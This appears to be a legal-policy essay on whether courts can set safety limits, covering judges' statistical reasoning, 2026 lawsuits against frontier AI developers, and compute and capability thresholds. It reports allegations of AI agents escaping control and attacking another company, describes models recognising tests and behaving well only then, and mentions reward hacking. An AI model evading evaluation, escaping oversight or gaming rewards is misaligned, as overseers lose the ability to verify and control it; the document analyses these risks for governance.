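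These results partly confirm Rehnquist's suspicion, but the judges were answering interview questions without the briefs, or the expert to explain the terms, that a judge in a long safety trial has. John Meixner and Shari Diamond suggest in *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) that judges may deal with error rates without using the term, by looking for ways an expert's method could have gone wrong.

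In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested whether judges notice flaws in scientific studies. They gave 144 Florida judges a description of a psychological study and asked whether they would admit it as evidence. In some versions the study had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no significant difference to the judges' decisions. In a real case the other side's lawyers would probably point out a missing control group, so the experiment supports the need for capable opposing lawyers more than it supports keeping science out of court. The result is more worrying for cases where one side argues badly or not at all.

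In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested how 167 federal magistrate judges reasoned about probability. In one problem, a barrel had broken loose and injured someone. Workers secured one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel broke loose 90 percent of the time, and a properly secured one 1 percent of the time. The judges had to estimate how likely it was that carelessness had caused the accident.

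Suppose workers secure 100 of 100,000 barrels carelessly, and 90 of those break loose. They secure the other 99,900 properly, and 999 of those break loose. So 90 of the 1,089 loose barrels, or about 8 percent, were carelessly secured. About 40 percent of the judges picked the right range, from 0 to 25 percent, and almost as many picked 76 to 100 percent. Judges who make this mistake could badly misread a safety test for a rare danger, because most of the test's alarms may be false even if it seldom misses a real danger. But an expert can explain the arithmetic in court in a minute.

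### How irrelevant numbers influence judges

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich also tested anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. The magistrate judges read about a plaintiff with severe injuries and decided how much money to award. Half of them first ruled on a request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, then the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The request was plainly hopeless because the injuries were worth far more. The judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000.

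In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll a pair of dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled 9 chose about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled 3. Most were junior lawyers rather than experienced judges, and the sample was small. But Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies and found a clear anchoring effect overall, though journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

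Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie found in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015) that judges who set a sentence in months chose shorter terms than judges who set it in years. A court can state an emission limit in tons a day, tons a year or a percentage, so a party that drafts the order may benefit from choosing the unit.

The figures that parties propose in a safety case usually contain some information, unlike a number rolled on dice. The two figures behind California's 137.5 percent prison cap, for example, came from people who knew prisons. But a party can influence the result by proposing an extreme number. Plaintiffs who want a 25 percent cut have a reason to ask for 40, and a defendant that proposes nothing gives up its chance to move the figure the other way. Judges can guard against this by asking how each side calculated its number before comparing the two.

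None of these experiments shows that judges are worse than regulators at choosing limits. Anchoring affects specialists too, and none of the experiments tested agency officials on the same problems. An agency has economists and statisticians who can check a draft number over several months, while a judge may have only two law clerks, also trained as lawyers. The experiments cannot measure how much such help improves a number, because each subject worked alone for a few minutes.

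### Does training help?

*Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011), by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, examined American antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006, some by judges who had taken a course in basic economics. Losing parties were more likely to appeal when a case involved complex economic evidence, and less likely to appeal when the judge had taken the course. The course seemed to reduce appeals only in simpler cases.

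An appeal is only a rough sign of a mistake, since it also depends on how much money is at stake and what lawyers think of their chances. Judges who sign up for an economics course may have been better at economics to begin with. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a short course can teach judges what a control group is or why base rates matter, but it won't enable them to check an expert's computer model.

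Training can also change what judges want. *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, examines a popular economics programme for federal judges. After attending, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave longer criminal sentences. The course may have taught them to analyse costs better, but it also seems to have changed how they weighed those costs against other things. A similar course for judges who set safety limits could influence how much risk they accept as well as how well they understand it, so it would matter who designed and paid for the course.

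## The 2026 lawsuits seeking limits on frontier AI models

In autumn 2026, plaintiffs in Florida and California asked state judges to restrain the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each request centres on a condition or a comparison rather than a numerical limit like the 20 tons of sulphur a day at Ducktown.

| | Florida | Four nonprofits | California |
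|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | OpenAI |
| Date | Motion of September 28 | Complaint of November 12 | Complaint of November 16 |
| Main request | No new models without third-party safety guardrails | No more capable systems, and no AI-directed research into them | An end to the danger from OpenAI's testing, plus penalties |
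| Kind of limit | Process | Comparison with present models | Process |
| Main legal theory | Consumer protection, public nuisance | Unfair competition | Unfair competition, public nuisance |

### Florida's list of orders

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. His ten claims include negligence, public nuisance and breaches of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and he seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

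In September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would normally bind OpenAI until the case ends. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wants OpenAI to do:

- develop no new models without independent safety guardrails
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
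- make ChatGPT less human-like, for instance in its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

A judge could write most of these orders without learning how a model works. The age of 13 comes from a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, and anyone can check whether a chatbot calls itself "I".

The ban on new models is much harder to write. Stan calls the guardrails "independent" and Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* calls them "third-party". Either word could describe an outsider who designs the safeguards, approves them or only inspects them. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so the judge would have to choose among these roles. The judge would also have to decide how safe a model must be, or leave that to the outsider, as the German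 judges in the Huaraz flood case at first did with their engineers.

The ban also goes further than Florida's consumer protection claim requires. If OpenAI deceived people about ChatGPT, a judge can order it to tell the truth without stopping it from building anything. The nuisance claim might support a broader order. But in the passage quoted in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), the state says OpenAI created the nuisance "by releasing ChatGPT in Florida without proper safeguards", which concerns release rather than development.

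In 2001 a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance suit against gun makers, partly because an order to redesign guns would have regulated the industry through the courts. OpenAI can make the same argument, but its position is weaker in one respect. It runs ChatGPT as an online service and can change it at any time, whereas the gun makers had no control over a gun once they had sold it.

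### A ban on anything more capable

The nonprofits are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their proposed ban uses present models as the benchmark, so a San Francisco judge would not have to find a safe level of capability. Judge Bright avoided a similar problem in the Lake Superior case when he told the iron-ore plant to match the air in St. Paul. But the benchmark is an odd one for these plaintiffs, because Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes present models as "already autonomously breaking the law and causing harm".

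Even if everyone agreed on how to measure capability, the judge would have to decide whose models set the limit. Holding each company to the level of its own best model would preserve the leader's advantage, while holding every company to the level of the best existing model would let the others keep developing until they caught up. The judge would also have to choose a date, because a limit based on the best models on the day of judgment would keep rising for as long as the case lasted.

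The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Judges decide these cases without juries. California's courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Under one test, the judge weighs the practice's harm against its usefulness, so a single trial judge would decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. Under another, the plaintiff must tie the claim to a policy in existing law, so the judge would have to look for a statute that applies to frontier models.

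Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits may be able to show this, but the companies will probably contest it.

California judges can also decline to hear an unfair competition claim that would draw them into complex policy. In 2007 an appeals court declined to hear a claim that nursing homes had broken a state minimum of 3.2 hours of nursing per patient a day. The legislature had already set the number, but the court thought the health department should check compliance. Another appeals court let a similar staffing claim go ahead in 2012. The AI companies will have a harder time arguing that a judge should decline, because California has no agency that licenses frontier models, so the judge would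 have nobody to leave the job to.

### The companies' own warnings

Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the defendants. The nonprofits cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Courts generally let a party use its opponent's statements as evidence, so the plaintiffs can begin to show danger without first winning a dispute between expert witnesses.

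These statements vary a lot in value. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, which sounds like a joke. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is more serious. According to the complaint, the company warns there that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. But companies have reason to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, since shareholders may sue over any they leave out.

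Amodei's 25 percent is an opinion, with no calculation that an opposing expert could check, and "really, really badly" could describe many outcomes. But even if a judge divided the figure by 100, the remaining risk of 0.25 percent, or 2.5 in a thousand, would exceed Justice Stevens's example of a significant risk in the Benzene case.

The warnings are much less help in choosing a remedy. A judge who believed them all would still not know whether the dangerous model is the next one or ten years away. The nonprofits answer that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, so any increase in capability adds to the risk. That is a factual claim about the state of AI safety research, and the companies' experts would surely dispute it. If it is true, a judge does not need to know where the danger begins, but a ban on all progress may stop much harmless work if the claim is only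 partly true.

### California and OpenAI's own promises

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta writes that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth if companies develop it safely. He wants a judge to abate, or remove, a public nuisance. He attributes the danger to how OpenAI tests its models and does not object to more capable models as such.

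Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public secure test environments and constant oversight, then left out safeguards during testing and broke its own internal policies. He says the company ignored or missed signs that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped. He alleges that in July OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked another company until that company told it days later. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

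If Bonta can prove this, his case suits a court much better than the nonprofits' does. OpenAI's policies supply the standard, so a judge can compare what the company promised with what it did, much as the D.C. Circuit compared the EPA's nuclear waste standard with the National Academy of Sciences' advice. But companies may write vaguer policies if they expect judges to enforce them, and OpenAI might keep every promise it has made about testing and still build a model that nobody can control.

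Any penalties would depend more on legal choices than technical ones. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each customer whom OpenAI misled, the maximum for a million customers would be $2.5 billion.

Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. Bonta's figure of 80 covers only one company and only losses of control during testing. A judge can't work out how often things go wrong from either figure without knowing how many tests the companies ran. Eighty failures in 1,000 tests would mean that the safeguards failed often, while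 80 in 100 million would mean that they nearly always worked, though even that might not be good enough if a single failure could be disastrous.

### Tied to the mast

Florida makes the unusual argument that the defendants want an injunction. Altman has called for AI development to slow down, and Florida argues in its motion that he and his company have "asked the government to tie them to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

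OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company would work with Florida and other states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". That is a fair answer to the claim that OpenAI has endorsed the order, because a company can favour a slowdown for everyone without agreeing to slow down alone while its rivals overtake it. An order against OpenAI might also do little for safety if customers and researchers moved to other companies, as the Dutch appeals court thought Shell's oil and gas customers would. The nonprofits' suit partly meets this objection by naming five companies, but it leaves out developers in China and elsewhere.

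Altman's statements are also less useful to a judge than the Dutch government's old 30 percent target was in Urgenda's case, because a general call to slow down contains no figure or test for the judge to adopt. But his statements make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that the danger is imaginary.

OpenAI had also stopped training its latest models a few days before Florida filed the motion. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it did so hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Condon counts this as its second halt in three months. The first followed the July attack, and in August *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also moving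 resources into safety.

The pause helps both sides. OpenAI can say that it stops when it should, and that there is no emergency requiring a court order while training is on hold. Florida can reply that the company must have restarted training after the first halt, since it stopped again in September. Courts are generally reluctant to drop a case just because the defendant has stopped voluntarily, since it could start again once the case is over. OpenAI and Florida agree, at least in public, that training should wait for better safeguards, but they disagree about whether OpenAI or someone outside it should judge when the safeguards are good enough.

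### Are courts too slow?

Florida and OpenAI spent the first three months of Florida's suit arguing over which court should hear it. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had moved the case to a federal court in Fort Pierce from Highlands County, where Uthmeier had filed it. Florida called OpenAI's arguments for the move "frivolous" and an attempt to delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

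By September 10 the federal judge had sent the case back to state court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) gives two reasons. State consumer claims do not fall under federal jurisdiction merely because they rest on violations of a federal law, and no federal law governs the field so completely that it turns them into federal claims. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT is dangerous, and OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides some of Florida's claims. In November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion for an injunction as "under deliberation".

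Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, predicted this sort of trouble before Florida sued. In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026), he argues that courts are too slow for AI and that the delay changes the results. His main example is the *New York Times*'s 2023 copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. By May 2026, the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and was still far from a decision in the trial court. In the first months of 2026, it moved from entry 1,082, about chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, about an expert's deposition. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion.

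Wilf-Townsend thinks this growth makes some rulings almost impossible, because most legal questions about AI could reasonably go either way and few judges will choose the answer that wrecks an industry much of the economy now depends on. By the time a court is ready to rule on whether companies may train models on copyrighted text, the companies have already spent fortunes on that training. He adds that delay can also hurt AI companies, since a hospital that cannot tell whether it would be liable for an AI tool's mistakes may decide not to use one.

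His argument about reliance applies less strongly to a ban on future models, because no business depends yet on a model that does not exist. An order that froze capability would let people keep every tool they already had. But investors have paid for data centres in the expectation of better models, and a judge would hear a great deal about their losses, as Judge Bright heard about the 3,000 jobs at Silver Bay.

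The argument that courts are too slow is harder to answer. After Georgia's first victory in the Ducktown case, the courts took eight years to set a limit in tons, and Judge Chen's ruling came almost as long after the fluoride petition. Developers could release several generations of AI models in that time. A temporary injunction is much faster, and Wilf-Townsend notes that Anthropic quickly won one against the Department of Defense after the department labelled it a supply chain risk. But that judge had to decide whether officials had overstepped their powers, which requires no engineering knowledge. A judge who rules quickly on whether a model is safe to build will have seen little of the evidence. Appeal courts can also act quickly, and the one in the Lake Superior case took two days to undo Judge Lord's closure of the plant.

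Wilf-Townsend would rather see lawmakers write clear rules, fund agencies to enforce them, or set up a system of competent outside auditors. Florida's motion asks a judge to create something like that audit system by injunction. An injunction could be quicker than a statute, but it would cover only one company, and the judge would have to find the auditors.

### Acting where legislatures have not

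The best argument for going to court is that nobody else seems ready to act. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it wanted to keep its lead over China. Some states have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has not given any agency the authority over them that the EPA has over power plants. As Chayes noted, a judge has to respond to a complaint, even if only to reject it.

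Judges can also force a company to hand over information. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In a lawsuit, a judge can order OpenAI to produce the rest and punish it for refusing. If records are still missing, the judge may be able to count their absence against OpenAI, as the Supreme Court did with the Ducktown company in 1915. Even if Bonta never gets an injunction, a trial might establish how often OpenAI loses control of its models and why.

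The usual alternative to an injunction is to let the company act and make it pay for any harm, which works when the harm is small enough to pay for. If Anthropic's warning about the insurance industry is right, no company could compensate the victims of a large enough AI disaster, and some disasters would leave no one alive to compensate. Lawyers call such harm irreparable, and courts issue injunctions partly to prevent it.

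The main problem with this argument is that a legislature that hasn't acted may have decided not to. Trump opposes a crackdown, and voters can hold him and Congress responsible for that. They have less control over a county judge whose order would affect people in every other state. Judge Wilkinson objected to North Carolina's rules governing power plants in Tennessee and Alabama. A Florida order against building new models would reach even further, since OpenAI does much of its development in California. A ban on ChatGPT for minors in Florida, or an order to stop calling it safe there, would be closer to what a Florida court ordinarily does.

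## Could a court fix or apply an AI compute or capability threshold?

Judges routinely apply numbers that legislatures have written, by interpreting the definition and deciding what happened. To set a limit for AI themselves, they would also have to choose what to measure and how much risk to accept. Laws in Europe, California and New York already contain a compute threshold, a legal line based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. None of them puts a number on a capability threshold, which is a line based on what a model can do.

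### Thresholds now in law

Lawmakers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, not its speed.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The Commission |
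| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish a report on the model and disclose critical safety incidents; larger companies must also publish a safety framework | The legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | The legislature |

None of these laws forbids training a model above the threshold. In Europe, crossing it only creates a presumption that the model poses a systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also impose the same duties on smaller models. Pistillo and colleagues think a compute threshold should work this way, as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny.

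If California's attorney general sued a developer under SB 53 for failing to publish a report, the judge would have to decide whether the model exceeded 10^26 FLOP and what the company did in response. The legislature has already set that threshold, just as the Dutch parliament had already set the target in the nitrogen case. The nonprofits suing the AI companies could not bring this claim, because only the attorney general can enforce SB 53.

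### What counts towards 10^26

Engineers estimate the compute for a model's first stage of training, called pretraining, with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

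Suppose a company trains a model with 2×10^11 active parameters on 5×10^13 tokens. The rule gives 6×10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. The company then uses another 5×10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. The total is now 1.1×10^26 FLOP.

SB 53 counts later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so the company seems to have crossed the line. But its lawyers could argue that much of the second stage was not training. During reinforcement learning, a model spends a lot of compute writing its attempts, and only afterwards does the company use the scores to adjust it. If the attempts took 3×10^25 of the 5×10^25, the result depends on whether the judge includes them:

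| What the judge counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6×10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and adjustments during reinforcement learning | 8×10^25 | No |
| All of the above and the model's attempts | 1.1×10^26 | Yes |

The company would probably lose, since the attempts serve only to train the model. Text that an older model writes to train a newer one is a harder case. The EU Act's preamble counts the compute used to make such text, while California's definition does not mention that compute.

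A lawyer could also misread the word "active". Many large models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. If this model had 2×10^12 parameters in total and used a tenth of them for each token, a lawyer who put the total into the rule would get 6×10^26, which is ten times too high.

### Records that would prove the total

To check the total, a judge would need the model's configuration file, which gives the number of parameters, and logs of how many tokens the company used at each stage. The judge would also need to know which earlier model the company started from, in case it presented the second stage as a separate product.

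An expert can check those figures against the hardware. Suppose the company used 50,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 operations a second in practice, for a total of 2×10^19 a second. At that speed, 6×10^25 operations take about 35 days and 1.1×10^26 take about 64 days. If the scheduling records show 64 days of work on the model, the company has to explain the other 29 days. A court-appointed expert could do this check in confidence without seeing the model's parameters or the text it learned from.

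Any figure for a model's compute will be approximate. European Commission guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, so an estimate of 1.1×10^26 could mean anything from 0.77×10^26 to 1.43×10^26. A court could still apply a threshold of 10^26 in a civil case, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not. If the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the model more likely than not exceeded the threshold.

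Records that a company makes before any dispute are more convincing than records reconstructed for trial. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute to make models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers.

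### Capable models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he thinks a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that "most" means the largest models could still exceed the threshold.

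Anthropic has been proposing a compute threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects it to cover more of Anthropic's models than its rivals' because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

Even a lower threshold would go out of date. Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1×10^25 in two years. A judge who put a compute limit in an injunction would need someone to keep revising it.

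### One score for capability

A judge could try to limit capability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 59 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, which Epoch AI reports for 264 models. The index uses a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so two models can have comparable scores even if they were run on different tests.

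The score has a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. If a court had set a limit of 155, the model's estimated score would be below the limit, but its true score could be above it.

An order would also have to specify whose version of the index applies. Anthropic's version is built mostly from internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models only in their public one.

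A fixed list of tests would make the order clearer, but the tests would eventually become useless. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a popular set of exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent, and an order banning any model that scored over 95 percent would never have stopped one.

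A more basic problem is that general ability isn't the same as danger. The Epoch index includes chess puzzles, and a model that gets better at them isn't necessarily more dangerous to the public.

### Perplexity and Kaplan's objections

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model typically gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, which is also lower for better predictors.

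Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A company can measure perplexity after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so a limit could stop a model's development early. Perplexity also reaches a ceiling more slowly than ordinary benchmarks do.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it ignores what models learn through reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives his figures for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

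| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on loss would have missed most of the progress in those years.

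Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. A developer can change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse without making the finished product weaker, and customers don't pay for low loss. To look weaker on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A court could simply forbid that trick, but it would have more trouble with a company that began training its models to predict several tokens at once, because that might be gaming or ordinary research.

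Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He compared four recent Claude models in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested. But if he is right, a judge who capped perplexity could make AI more dangerous, much as the underpass ruling in Fuller's example might have led to deaths.

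The companies' published figures are not comparable either. OpenAI reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra on its own code, and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2 on its own measure. A judge who compared the two numbers directly would wrongly conclude that Anthropic was far ahead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test text. Measuring the loss per character would then correct for differences in how companies divide text into tokens.

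*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) raises a smaller, more technical doubt. It proves that perplexity can be a misleading way to choose between models. A model can have low perplexity on a sequence that it still gets wrong.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including a finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica also wants more attention to how much of the work of building new models AI does (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Several measures are harder to game than one, but a judge would have to decide what happens when the measures give conflicting results.

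### Tests that a model can recognise

Dangerous-capability tests are more relevant than compute to the law's aim of preventing harm. A tester might check whether a model can break into a simulated computer network or guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recommends using compute to decide which models to test, then restricting only those found dangerous. This approach would suit a court because the judge could base restrictions on evidence about the particular model.

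However, some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10 percent of real tasks of a certain kind. It detects 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those, so it misbehaves in only 1 percent of tests. The chance that it passes 100 tests in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If it never detected a test, the chance would be 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000.

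A clean record is therefore weak evidence that such a model is safe, while a failure is still strong evidence of danger. This makes the burden of proof very important. Plaintiffs who have to prove danger may have no evidence to show the judge, and a developer that has to prove safety may be unable to do so even if its model is harmless. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic or by giving the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities, but both usually require the developer's cooperation.

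### When the defendant holds the proof

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, write that people who sue over an AI system must show why they need access to it before they can get that access, and often cannot show this without already having it. The company can also object that its models are trade secrets or that disclosure would violate its users' privacy.

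Courts refused to order disclosure of the source code in 21 of 24 disputes over TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. A California court relied partly on published studies that found the program reliable. A New Jersey court that ordered disclosure pointed out that the program's developer had written six of the seven such studies. Defence experts in that case could also cite a similar program, in which a hidden choice exaggerated the likelihood of guilt. They knew about that choice only because an earlier judge had ordered that program's developer to hand over the code.

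The problem is worse for frontier models because the most capable ones may not be public. By November 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. A plaintiff's expert with an ordinary subscription could test only the released model. Companies also update and retire models, so a judge may need to order a company early in the case to preserve a copy of the model in dispute.

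Cen and colleagues point out that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. An expert who cannot inspect a model's internals may learn as much by questioning it extensively, if given enough computing power and the company's logs. Judges could use such substitutes to avoid all-or-nothing disputes over company secrets.

### Borrowing a number from a statute

The simplest order would forbid a company from training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The judge could cite two state laws for the figure and would not have to calculate anything.

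But the legislatures chose 10^26 to decide who must file reports, and they let companies exceed it. A judge who made it a ceiling would be using it for a purpose they had not approved, much as Judge Thornburg used North Carolina's limits for plants in other states. McCandlish's disclosure also shows that a company could obey such an order and still build some of the most capable models in the world.

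The judge could use the threshold as it was intended, to select models for closer scrutiny, and require independent tests for any model trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The order would then not treat the threshold as the point where danger begins. I still expect some dangerous models to fall below it and go untested, so this works better as a first step than as a complete remedy.

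### Freezing capability at today's level

A judge enforcing the nonprofits' proposed freeze would have to define the AI-directed research it bans. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write such a definition for a voluntary agreement or a statute. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss dangerous work, and note that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does.

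That is a sensible preference for a treaty or a statute, but courts are supposed to keep an injunction no broader than the harm requires. A judge who knowingly banned harmless research would risk reversal on appeal. But a narrower ban could let companies relabel their work as safety research, because making a model better at fixing its own safety flaws may also make it better at programming.

One reply is to limit resources, which are easier to count than ideas. Larsen and Dean suggest capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research, and estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year. An auditor could check compliance using the same scheduling records that show how much compute a training run took. But the cap still depends on a definition of capability research, and companies would keep discovering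 better methods with the compute the cap still allowed. If the order ended, they could use all those discoveries at once.

### Leaving approval to a third party

Florida has requested an order that would bar OpenAI from developing a new model until an outsider approved its safeguards. The judge would not need a numerical threshold, and the outsider could adapt the tests as models changed.

But the outsider might end up deciding how much risk the public must accept, as the engineers in the Huaraz flood case did at first. The Microsoft ruling on special masters also limits how much of the decision an American judge can hand over.

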